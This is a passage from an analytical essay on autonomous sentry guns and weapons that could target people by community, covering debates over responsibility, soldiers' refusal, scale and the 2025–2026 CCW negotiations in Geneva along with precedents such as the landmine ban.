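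Sparrow defends the first premise as the least that people owe their enemies. If no one accepts responsibility for a death, the killers have treated the dead like vermin, and the relatives cannot learn who killed them or why. On the third premise, he argues that programmers who warned the buyer about a flaw have passed the risk on to the buyer. Once a system learns from experience, blaming its programmers for its choices is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. An army can still decide to blame the commander, as it does when a shell lands off target, but it may then punish someone for a choice they did not control. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

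In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller use the same comparison against him. They consider the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. They have no doubt that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out, because they armed the children knowing what would probably follow. Likewise, they argue, someone who lets a learner drive off alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent, and whoever arms a nearly autonomous machine and sends it out is responsible in the same way.

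This reply is convincing for turrets, and Sparrow's own argument excludes most of them, because he says that existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line is predictable, so the person who set that rule can answer for the deaths, as can an owner who deliberately sets a gun to select one community. Human Rights Watch accepts that people who use a weapon with clear intent to kill unlawfully could probably face criminal charges, and German courts convicted the East German officials responsible for the self-firing devices on the border. The argument about responsibility is therefore weak against deliberate group targeting. In practice, it is difficult to prove who set the profile, particularly if a militia keeps no records.

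The argument that nobody can be held responsible is stronger when a gun's learned profile makes it fire mostly at one community without anyone intending this. Human Rights Watch examines command responsibility, the rule that makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An operator may be unable to foresee what the gun will do, and cannot punish it afterwards. But the rule fits badly because the officer who switches on the gun is using a weapon rather than commanding a subordinate, and courts already judge whether people use weapons recklessly. After several innocent people from one neighbourhood have died, the officer can foresee the next death, so the gap in responsibility concerns only the first few victims.

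Simpson and Müller also leave a responsibility gap, but a smaller one. They compare weapons with a bridge that engineers have built to withstand any flood likely to occur more than once in 300 years. If a worse flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted money that others needed. Similarly, a state might permissibly use a robot that attacked one civilian for every hundred fighters, and nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller require that the robot put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows.

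They answer the objection that civilians never agreed to the risk with the example of a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam could burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are safer overall. Whether a turret also makes people safer depends on what would happen without it. If soldiers were already shooting into the street, a turret that fires more selectively might make residents safer. If the alternative is an unarmed fence or no post at all, the turret adds to their danger and fails the first condition. The villagers' own council also built the dam, whereas the council that puts up a turret may belong to the community on the other side and would then be setting an acceptable error rate for people who have no vote in it.

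To narrow the gap, Heyns's United Nations report proposes that states assign responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, fit it with recording devices, and review all footage whenever it kills anyone. They could also split responsibility among the people involved. Suing the manufacturer is a poor substitute, since victims would often have to bring a case in a foreign country without the money to do so. Heyns also wants more emphasis on the responsibility of states, but this does not help when an armed group owns the weapon.

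### Soldiers who would not shoot

Governments that wanted to kill large numbers of their own people have usually needed many others to do it for them. Some of those others have refused. The argument from refusal treats this as a check on rulers:

1. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on civilians, especially on neighbours or people like themselves.
2. Leaders who depend on many soldiers must therefore reckon with refusal before they order a massacre.
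3. A gun that fires by itself will carry out whatever rule its owners have given it.
4. Replacing soldiers with such guns therefore removes a check on leaders who would order a massacre.

The closest case to an automated turret occurred on 29 October 1956, the first day of the Suez war. Israeli border police were ordered to shoot anyone who broke a curfew in a group of Arab villages in Israel. Commanders had moved the curfew forward to five o'clock that afternoon, and people working in the fields did not know. At Kafr Qasim, a platoon shot dead 48 of them, including women and children, as they came home. Officers at other villages had the same order but mostly let latecomers through, whereas automated guns set to fire at anyone outdoors after five would have shot them too. An Israeli court later convicted eight of the men and held that soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, though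 all eight were free by 1960.

Soldiers have also refused to use force against people of another religion. In April 1930, Hindu soldiers of the Garhwal Rifles refused to act against Muslim protesters in Peshawar, in British India, and a court martial sent several of them to prison for years. Other troops did fire on the crowds. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his unit, one of the Chinese army's strongest, against the demonstrators in Beijing. He was also imprisoned, and the unit took part in the massacre under another commander.

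Critics of the argument can point to people who could have refused to kill but did not. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp told about 500 German reserve policemen in the Polish town of Józefów that they were going to shoot the town's Jews, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The historian Christopher Browning estimated that between a tenth and a fifth of the men assigned to the shooting dropped out during the day. The rest continued until about 1,500 people were dead. In Rwanda, very many civilians helped kill their neighbours. Hatred can also start a massacre that no leader has ordered, and a gun that fires only at armed attackers would not add to the killing.

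Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) quotes its lead author, Bonnie Docherty, who accepts that soldiers and police often commit terrible violations but thinks it "would be worse to replace them with machines", because people are at least able to uphold human rights. That ability alone does not show that people are better than machines, since a person who can behave well may still behave worse than a machine. Heyns gives a better reason, warning that weapons calibrated to meet the minimum standard set for soldiers would never exceed it, whereas some soldiers do. The officers who ignored the curfew order in 1956 are an example.

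The evidence for a natural human resistance to killing is weaker than campaigners suggest. Human Rights Watch relies on a retired US Army Ranger who wrote that many soldiers would die before overcoming it, and the best-known figures come from a disputed American study of infantrymen who did not fire in the Second World War. But the possibility of disobedience may deter leaders from ordering killings even without a strong natural resistance, because leaders cannot be sure in advance which units will obey, even if most people do.

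Remote-controlled guns still have human operators who can refuse to fire, but far fewer of them than a force of guards. Suppose one person in twenty would refuse an order to shoot neighbours. The chance that at least one would refuse is more than 99% among a hundred guards but about 14% among three operators, and leaders planning a massacre would pick operators they expected to obey. One refusal seldom stops a massacre, though the person who refused may encourage others to do the same and can later give evidence. Seeing the victims does not guarantee restraint either. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators in Ukraine's Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on camera, and that these killings were crimes against humanity.

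When force is automated, some of the power to refuse passes from soldiers to the people who make the software. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but the programme carried on with other companies. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly relied on Palantir's Maven system to identify priority targets in their campaign against Iran in 2026. Engineers have to refuse before they know who the victims will be, whereas a soldier at a checkpoint can refuse after seeing that the people in front of him are farmers. Employers can also usually replace an engineer who refuses.

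### A few people against a whole community

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. A company's director shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills, and says that a $25 million order could kill half a city, "the bad half". Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill senators from only one party, and later students who had shared a political video online. The film was made for the talks in Geneva, and both attacks are examples of group targeting. Russell's argument is about numbers:

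1. Killing many members of a group has usually taken many willing people or very expensive weapons.
2. When weapons find and attack people by themselves, the number of victims depends on the number of weapons, not on the number of attackers.
3. Such weapons will become cheap, and small groups will get hold of them.
4. A few people will therefore be able to kill many members of any group that a sensor or a list can pick out.

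Paul Scharre, the former US Army sniper, answered the film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* a month later. He accepted that the technology was plausible but said the story rested on four doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments would fail to keep the drones from terrorists, and that terrorists would be able to launch large coordinated attacks. Russell and three colleagues published a reply in the same magazine in January 2018.

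Events since then have supported each side on different points. Russia and Ukraine now make small attack drones by the million, so mass production no longer looks doubtful. However, they make them mainly to use against each other's forces, and people still fly most of them. Scharre was right that defences would appear. Ukraine has hung nets over roads, both armies jam radio links, and Ukraine's automated turrets shoot drones down. None of these defences stops every drone, and civilians have less protection than soldiers.

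Armed groups have also obtained drones without any government's permission. The Islamic State dropped explosives from commercial drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. It needed pilots to fly them, so the attacks don't show that a small group can kill on the scale shown in the film. According to Human Rights Watch, forces aligned with one of Libya's rival governments reportedly used an autonomous weapon, Turkey's Kargu-2, so such weapons may already have spread beyond the largest military powers.

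Heyns warned in a United Nations report that the first states to own autonomous weapons would not keep their advantage, and that criminal cartels or private individuals might intercept such weapons and turn them on civilians. Armed groups can capture weapons instead of building them. In 2014 the Islamic State captured large stocks of the Iraqi army's equipment when it took Mosul. A group that captures an ordinary rifle still needs somebody willing to aim it, but with a gun that selects people by itself, it may need only someone who can change the target profile. The risk of capture is a reason to limit what states make and store, even if armed groups ignore the limits.

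Fixed turrets do not fit the film's story well because they cannot move around to find victims. Their owners also have to hold the site and keep the guns supplied and repaired, so turrets would be of little use to someone secretly planning to kill thousands of people in an afternoon.

Access to these weapons is a greater concern than their speed. In 2016 Robert Bunker and Alma Keshavarz, writing for a research office of the US Army, collected cases of armed groups in Syria and Iraq using remote-controlled rifles and machine guns. Most of the weapons were crude, but they show that groups without a state's resources can already use a gun without exposing the gunner.

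Turrets also reduce the number of guards needed to hold positions over time. Ten posts with two guards each, working in three shifts, take sixty guards. If the guns fired by themselves, a handful of people might keep the posts going for years. A small militia could then close a road, a well or a market to one community for much longer than its numbers would otherwise allow. People who must pass the gun to reach water cannot avoid it as they could an ordinary firing position, so confinement could partly substitute for the range that the drones have in the film. The scale argument therefore applies to turrets mainly in sieges and blockades, and only where the owners already control the ground.

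### Gas and sponge-tipped rounds

These arguments are mostly about killing, but some also apply to less-lethal force. The argument from dignity applies in a weaker form. Heyns and Human Rights Watch write about decisions to take life, though Asaro thinks similar arguments might cover automated decisions to arrest people, detain them or restrict their movement. A gun that gasses someone because of a sensor match hurts a person whose case nobody has considered. People accept many automated decisions that harm them, such as fines from speed cameras, but they can dispute a fine before they pay it. Someone who has been gassed can only complain afterwards, so the objection to the gun is stronger.

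Sparrow's responsibility argument covers only killing, because its first premise is about deaths in war. Human Rights Watch makes a broader version of the argument based on the right to a remedy, which applies to violations of every human right. A man who loses an eye to a sponge-tipped round needs someone to hold responsible as much as a dead man's family does. He also has a better chance of finding out what happened, since he can testify about where he was standing and whether he heard a warning.

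Police who would refuse to shoot demonstrators may be willing to gas them, so replacing police with machines removes a weaker check on force when the weapons are mild. But fear of the machines may still keep protesters at home. Human Rights Watch quotes Asaro's warning that tyrants could stay in power by threatening automated violence, without having to use it often. A government could probably put more automated guns in public squares if it called them non-lethal than if they fired bullets.

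Human rights experts have proposed different limits on automated force. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. This does not cover a launcher that can fire only gas. In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, had written that officers should "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". Their rule covers gas as well as bullets, and it is better for turrets because owners can change the ammunition.

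The scale argument applies almost equally to less-lethal turrets. A few people could use gas to keep one community away from a road or a place of worship night after night, and might cause less outrage than if they shot people. Parents would probably move away from a street that filled with gas every evening. Forcing a population out of its homes can be a crime against humanity even if nobody dies.

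## Proposed international rules and the negotiations in Geneva

Critics who make these arguments want governments to adopt a treaty that reflects them. States have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Some governments hold that existing law is enough. A larger group of governments wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross and the campaigners of Stop Killer Robots want to ban every autonomous weapon that targets people.

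Three hypothetical guns make the positions easier to compare. The border gun fires by itself on anyone who enters a border strip. The checkpoint launcher, like the one in Hebron, fires gas or sponge-tipped rounds at a target that a soldier has chosen. The sect turret fires by itself at people whom its software classifies as members of one sect.

### Existing law is enough

Russia and the United States are the main supporters of relying on existing law. In September 2026 Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting for that year's review conference that Moscow did not see "any convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Russia accepts that humans must control such weapons, but the delegate said the forms of control "should be left up to states to decide". The American delegate asked for more work on how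 existing rules apply and for states to share their practices voluntarily.

The United States has much more detailed rules for its own forces. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot, so an officer who chooses the place, the hours and the target profile may have exercised enough judgment. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it.

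Weapons exempt from that review include those whose targets are selected by an operator, and supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases and ships from sudden attack. The second exemption covers only "materiel targets", so it would apply to a gun that shoots down drones but not to one that fires at people. A gun that fires at people is still not banned, because the officials may approve it, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. By late September it had not published a new version, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report.

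Under this position, an army at war could use the border gun if it could follow the rules on distinction and precautions. The US military would need its officials' approval first, but the Department of Homeland Security, which guards the Mexican border, would not, because the directive binds only the Pentagon. Outside war, human rights law would rule out the border gun in almost every case. The checkpoint launcher would remain legal, subject to the ordinary rules on police use of force.

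The argument that existing law is sufficient is most persuasive for turrets that select targets by religious sect. Killing civilians for their religion is already a war crime in an armed conflict and murder outside one, so a new treaty is hardly needed to make it illegal. But prosecutors usually act after people have died, and existing law does little to stop companies from selling these turrets.

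### Ban some systems and regulate the rest

Diplomats call the second position the two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and set conditions for the others, such as limits on the area and duration of their use. A naval gun that shoots down missiles would stay legal. A Swiss delegate described the approach as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to a United Nations transcript. France also supports it.

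The two-tier approach would ban only weapons that the law of war already forbids anyone to use, so most of what it would add is in its conditions on other weapons. Those conditions would determine whether an army could use the border gun. An army might meet them on a sealed strip during a war if it switched the gun on for a few hours when it expected an attack, but it would not meet them beside a field where farmers work. The approach would not restrict the checkpoint launcher, because a soldier chooses each target.

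Its ban on attacking civilians would cover the use of the sect turret. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the turret itself, because the owner could say that the gun is lawful and only its setting was wrong. Nobody could seize such a gun at a port on the ground that it had no lawful use, since the same machine with a different setting might defend a base against drones.

### Ban autonomous weapons that target people

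In August 2026 the ICRC proposed that states ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any others whose target profile represents people. The proposal would still allow autonomous weapons to attack missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects that police would start using them if armies had them.

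This would outlaw the border gun everywhere, even on ground that only enemy soldiers could reach. The checkpoint launcher would stay legal as long as the soldier actually chose the targets, though Stop Killer Robots also wants rules to make such control meaningful.

The ban would make the sect turret easier to investigate, an advantage its supporters could emphasize more. Investigators would only have to show that the gun fires at people by itself, without finding out whether its software selects them by sect, which may be impossible with a learned profile. But the ban would not apply if the owners had a remote operator use the same gun and pick victims by sect. Prosecutors would then have to rely on existing law.

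The main drawback of the ban is that it rules out the most defensible use of sentry guns, an officer switching them on against an invading army. Governments that expect an invasion will care more about this than others.

All of the positions would allow the checkpoint launcher and treat the sect turret as illegal. They differ on the border gun and on how early anyone could act against the sect turret. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that a "ban or bust" debate can hide points on which states already agree.

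### The December 2025 draft

The chair's draft of December 2025 follows the two-tier approach. Its opening lines record only provisional consensus, on the understanding that nothing is agreed until everything is. The GGE on LAWS draft contains four prohibitions:

- States may not use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason.
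- They may not use one if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires.
- They may not direct one at civilians.
- They must not make, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for a small number for training and for developing countermeasures.

The rule about anticipating effects is the most important one for turrets. An officer who left an automated gun running beside a street for months would probably violate that rule. Humanitarian law already contains the first three prohibitions in some form, but they are useful because they state plainly how that law applies to a new weapon. The clause on making and transferring weapons is more useful for prevention, because it applies to factories and exporters before anyone is hurt. However, it would not cover most turrets, since almost all of them have some lawful use.

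The control measures are more specific, but the draft says only that states "should" take them. An autonomous weapon would operate under a responsible chain of command, with humans assessing the legal questions and giving due regard to ethics. Its users would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and would be able to switch the weapon off in time. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, which would prevent a turret from changing its criteria for identifying enemies while in use.

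A fixed turret easily meets the limit on area because it cannot move. The limit on duration is harder to meet because owners buy sentry guns to stand guard day and night. Limiting the number of engagements would reduce the harm from software errors. At the hypothetical checkpoint where 100 of the 109 people flagged were civilians, a gun that had to stop after three engagements would still have about a 77% chance of shooting only civilians. But it could not shoot any of the others until a human had checked what it was doing.

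The last control measure would keep autonomous weapons inside a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". A person is not an object, so read literally, the clause would bar aiming autonomous weapons at anyone, including soldiers. The ICRC reads it as limiting targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a bus that carries troops temporarily, which an autonomous weapon might strike after it has gone back to carrying civilians. Either reading would have ruled out the border gun and allowed a gun used against drones.

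That would have given supporters of a ban much of what they wanted without using the word "ban", but only as a recommendation, since it used the word "should". This is presumably why the Red Cross also asked for an explicit prohibition.

The draft also covers the weapon's whole life. States should review its legality, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators, and reduce unintended bias and automation bias. They should review it again after any modification that significantly affects how it selects targets, such as adding features associated with one sect to a turret's target profile. Because a lawyer from the same government would do this review, it would be a safeguard against a rogue unit but not against a hostile state.

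### What the September 2026 text left out

The chair's July draft no longer contained the limit to military objects, and in August the Red Cross asked delegates to put it back.

On 3 September the chair also removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening duties states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of such weapons being diverted to others. Of all the deletions, this one matters most for sectarian conflicts, because armed groups often get their weapons from states.

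On the last night, American and Russian diplomats pushed through further cuts in a meeting of about 15 hours that was closed to cameras and campaigners, according to the Washington Post report that InternetUA summarised. They removed requirements that the weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", that users consider ethics, and that a human check targets identified by artificial intelligence before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gave the same account. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as the others, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

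The newspaper relied on three unnamed people and on documents. Delegates' public statements support the outline of its account. Austria spoke of "important paragraphs deleted" and of last-minute changes by a few delegations. Panama regretted the loss of the ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human control. France, which was much happier with the result, said that experts still had to work on legal reviews of modified weapons and on limits to a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Nobody said on the record which country had removed which parts of the text.

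The United States probably did not want other governments to judge whether its weapons were reliable enough. It cannot have thought it unreasonable to require reliability, since its own directive requires realistic testing.

Delegates adopted the text by consensus on 4 September, and the Dutch foreign minister announced it the next day as an agreement among 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text contains the new definition, prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility. Italy's delegate said people exercise this control "directly or indirectly". A government could therefore argue that the officer who set the border gun's firing rule had controlled the gun indirectly.

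Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey interprets "must" throughout the text as referring to duties it already has. This interpretation matters because Turkey, like the United States and Israel, never accepted Additional Protocol I's detailed rules on precautions.

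On these readings, the border gun's legal position is roughly the same as under existing law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report fell short of the progress delegates had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That is partly right, because negotiators could restore the missing clauses, but the states that removed them would take part again and have a veto.

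### Russia's refusal of the word "negotiate"

The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. Jurist reported that during the conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

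The fullest account of the week is by Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that has criticised the opponents of negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. One suggested alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate".

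The supporters then gave way step by step. The "protocol" became an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements", which left its legal force unsettled. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates had heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, states had dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

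The group of experts now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will choose between the two only after the drafting. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but in March the chair of the talks already expected states to miss that deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

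The verb "elaborate" would not prevent a treaty on autonomous weapons if Russia wanted one. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted a binding treaty. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the experts could now produce a handbook of good practice and still fulfil their mandate.

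The bigger obstacle is the consensus rule. It allows a single great power to block a decision (Creutz, 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). Defenders of the rule usually argue that a text accepted by the main military powers will bind the armies that matter. South Korea made this point in September when it asked for all major states to be in the process. The argument would be stronger if those powers had offered something in return for their veto.

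### Landmines and blinding lasers

Supporters of a ban cite two earlier treaties, one of which is the CCW's Protocol IV. States adopted it in October 1995 to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not yet used such weapons widely, and ICRC (2026) cites the protocol as proof that early action works. It also shows that great-power opposition to a ban can end quickly, since US Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that such weapons were lawful and the Pentagon changed its policy only weeks before states adopted the protocol.

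Blinding lasers were easier to give up than sentry guns would be. Few armies depended on them, and soldiers had a strong interest in the ban because they would have been the ones blinded. The protocol also covers only weapons designed to blind, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, although some of these can damage eyes. The Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon depends on capability rather than purpose, so a ban on everything it covers would reach much further. The Red Cross wording avoids some of this problem by applying to weapons "designed or used" to target people.

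The landmine ban is closer to turrets in substance. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans mines that are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and the Red Cross used the same wording in its proposal. The convention still allows a soldier to set off a similar charge by hand when he sees the enemy coming. It thus separates weapons that a soldier chooses to set off from those that the victim sets off, but it covers only explosive munitions, not guns.

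States had first tried to deal with mines inside the CCW. Many thought the restrictions they agreed there in 1996 were too weak, so Canada invited willing governments to write a full ban outside the CCW. About 160 states belong to the resulting treaty, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined, but open trade in these mines has almost stopped.

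Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and decided they might need mines to stop an invasion. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it too was pulling out, although the convention does not let a party leave during an armed conflict.

These withdrawals are a bad sign for a total ban on self-firing guns. The five governments left the mine ban because of the threat of invasion, and defending against invasion is also the strongest argument for sentry guns. They might not join a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and if they did, they would probably leave it under the same threat.

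However, the mine ban convention held for more than 25 years, and the states that left had to give public notice and wait six months. None of them left to lay mines between two communities in its own territory. States could perhaps make a ban last longer by applying its strictest rules to places where civilians live, but they would then have to argue over every place that is not clearly inside or outside that category.

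### Cheating, rivals and armed groups

Opponents of a treaty object that nobody could verify compliance, because the owner of a remote-controlled gun can make it autonomous by changing its software. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit factories, but an inspector would learn little from the outside of a turret, and governments are unlikely to let anyone examine its software. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data.

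A ban could be useful even without inspectors. The landmine ban and the laser protocol have no inspectorate, yet most members have complied with them. Members of the mine ban report to one another every year, and campaigners track mine use in the field. The ban on shooting prisoners also has no inspectors, but it is useful because armies train soldiers to follow it and courts can enforce it afterwards. Export officials and company lawyers would also help enforce a ban away from the battlefield.

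A fixed turret is easier to check than most autonomous weapons because it stands in one place for years, in view of the people it threatens, and a monitoring mission can visit it. Witnesses may also have evidence of how quickly it fires. People need at least about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, so if a gun regularly fires faster than that after somebody appears, no human approved those shots. A slower shot doesn't show that a person approved it, since a program can also wait. An outright ban would be simpler to verify than a rule about the quality of human control, because inspectors would only have to establish whether the gun can fire at a person without an operator, not how long the operator usually looks at the screen.

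Governments also fear that rivals would cheat and gain an advantage. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) identifies this fear as the main obstacle to agreement on military AI. How reasonable the fear is depends on what the weapons target. A military that gave up autonomous defences against missiles while its enemy kept them could lose ships within minutes, which is why even the Red Cross would allow such defences.

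Against people on foot, a side that kept the rules would lose much less, since its operators could still fire from a safe distance. A fixed gun has less need than a drone to act alone, because it does not have to depend on radio links that the enemy can jam. The main loss would come in a mass attack with more attackers than the operators could handle. At Netiv HaAsara, where one operator had four guns, the army could have solved that problem with three more control stations. These would have cost less than an arms race, though the army would have needed soldiers to staff them.

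Some armed groups do agree to restrictions on weapons. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, has persuaded more than 50 of them to sign a pledge against anti-personnel mines. Some signed because they wanted recognition, and some because mines had injured their own supporters. Under a 2001 amendment, the CCW also binds every party to an internal armed conflict on the territory of a state that has accepted the amendment, including armed groups that have signed nothing.

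Many armed groups would ignore a treaty, and some still make and lay their own mines. A treaty could affect them mostly by leaving fewer self-firing guns for them to capture or buy, but it would not stop them from making crude weapons at home. It could also require member states to make setting up such a gun a crime, as the landmine ban does for mines, so that police could arrest someone before the gun had hurt anyone.

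The objection that armed groups would ignore a new ban also weakens the case for relying on existing law. A militia that ignores a ban is unlikely to obey the rule of distinction, which requires much finer judgment. A simple ban would at least make it clear to the militia's neighbours, and to any mediator, that an automated gun on a roof is illegal whoever it is aimed at.

### What a CCW instrument would leave out

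Like the convention itself, even a strong CCW protocol would not apply to peacetime policing or riots, and many sectarian conflicts stay at that level most of the time. If a police force put the border gun on a fence between two districts, the protocol would not cover it until the violence became an armed conflict. Even then, the Geneva definition would exclude launchers with an operator, and might exclude autonomous ones that can only injure people.

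The existing rules on police force apply to all these guns, but no treaty sets out specific rules for machines based on them. The European Union has come closest to doing this for the targeting of people by group. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or political opinions. But the ban exempts some uses in law enforcement, and the whole act excludes systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A ministry could therefore try to avoid the act by claiming that its turret was a matter of national security.

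States that want more than the CCW can deliver could extend the Geneva process, adapt it or replace it (SIPRI, 2025). Panama suggested in September that states explore Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of members to call a conference on a new protocol. The conference would probably still have to adopt the protocol by consensus, so a single state could block it at that stage.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote and can discuss policing and human rights as well as war. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons, which took place in New York the following May. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, though more than 150 states supported it. Assembly resolutions are not binding by themselves, but the Assembly can adopt a treaty and open it for signature.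 In April 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked the text at a conference that worked by consensus.

Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as Canada and its partners did over landmines and Norway and its partners did over cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots (2026) favours going ahead without the states that refuse. Russia, India, South Africa and South Korea all warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere or splitting them among several forums. Their worry has some basis, since rival texts with different definitions would let a government choose the weaker one. But these states don't all want the same outcome. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, while Russia does not and is content for the talks to continue without one.

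Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations, and a separate treaty would probably start without them. Israel has used guns against people on a fixed boundary more than anyone else, so the treaty would not cover the best-known turrets. It could still bind future buyers, and the fall in the mine trade suggests that companies respond when most of their potential customers can no longer buy.

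Voluntary declarations are quicker but have lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the text of the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Such declarations concern armies, so they also leave out police.

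The campaign for an explicit ban on targeting people has continued since the November conference. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) called on states to return to a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In 2027 the experts could add this prohibition to their draft, but Russia and the United States could take it out again.

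For two hostile communities, a local agreement may come sooner than any treaty. In 1989 the Turkish army and the Greek Cypriot National Guard agreed with UN peacekeepers to withdraw soldiers from some of the closest positions in Nicosia, where the two sides had faced each other across a street. A ceasefire could similarly ban self-firing guns along a line, or require an operator at each one and let monitors inspect the controls. Such terms would bind armed groups as well as governments, and would apply whether the violence legally counted as a war or a riot. They would last only as long as the ceasefire, but monitors already on the line could visit every gun.
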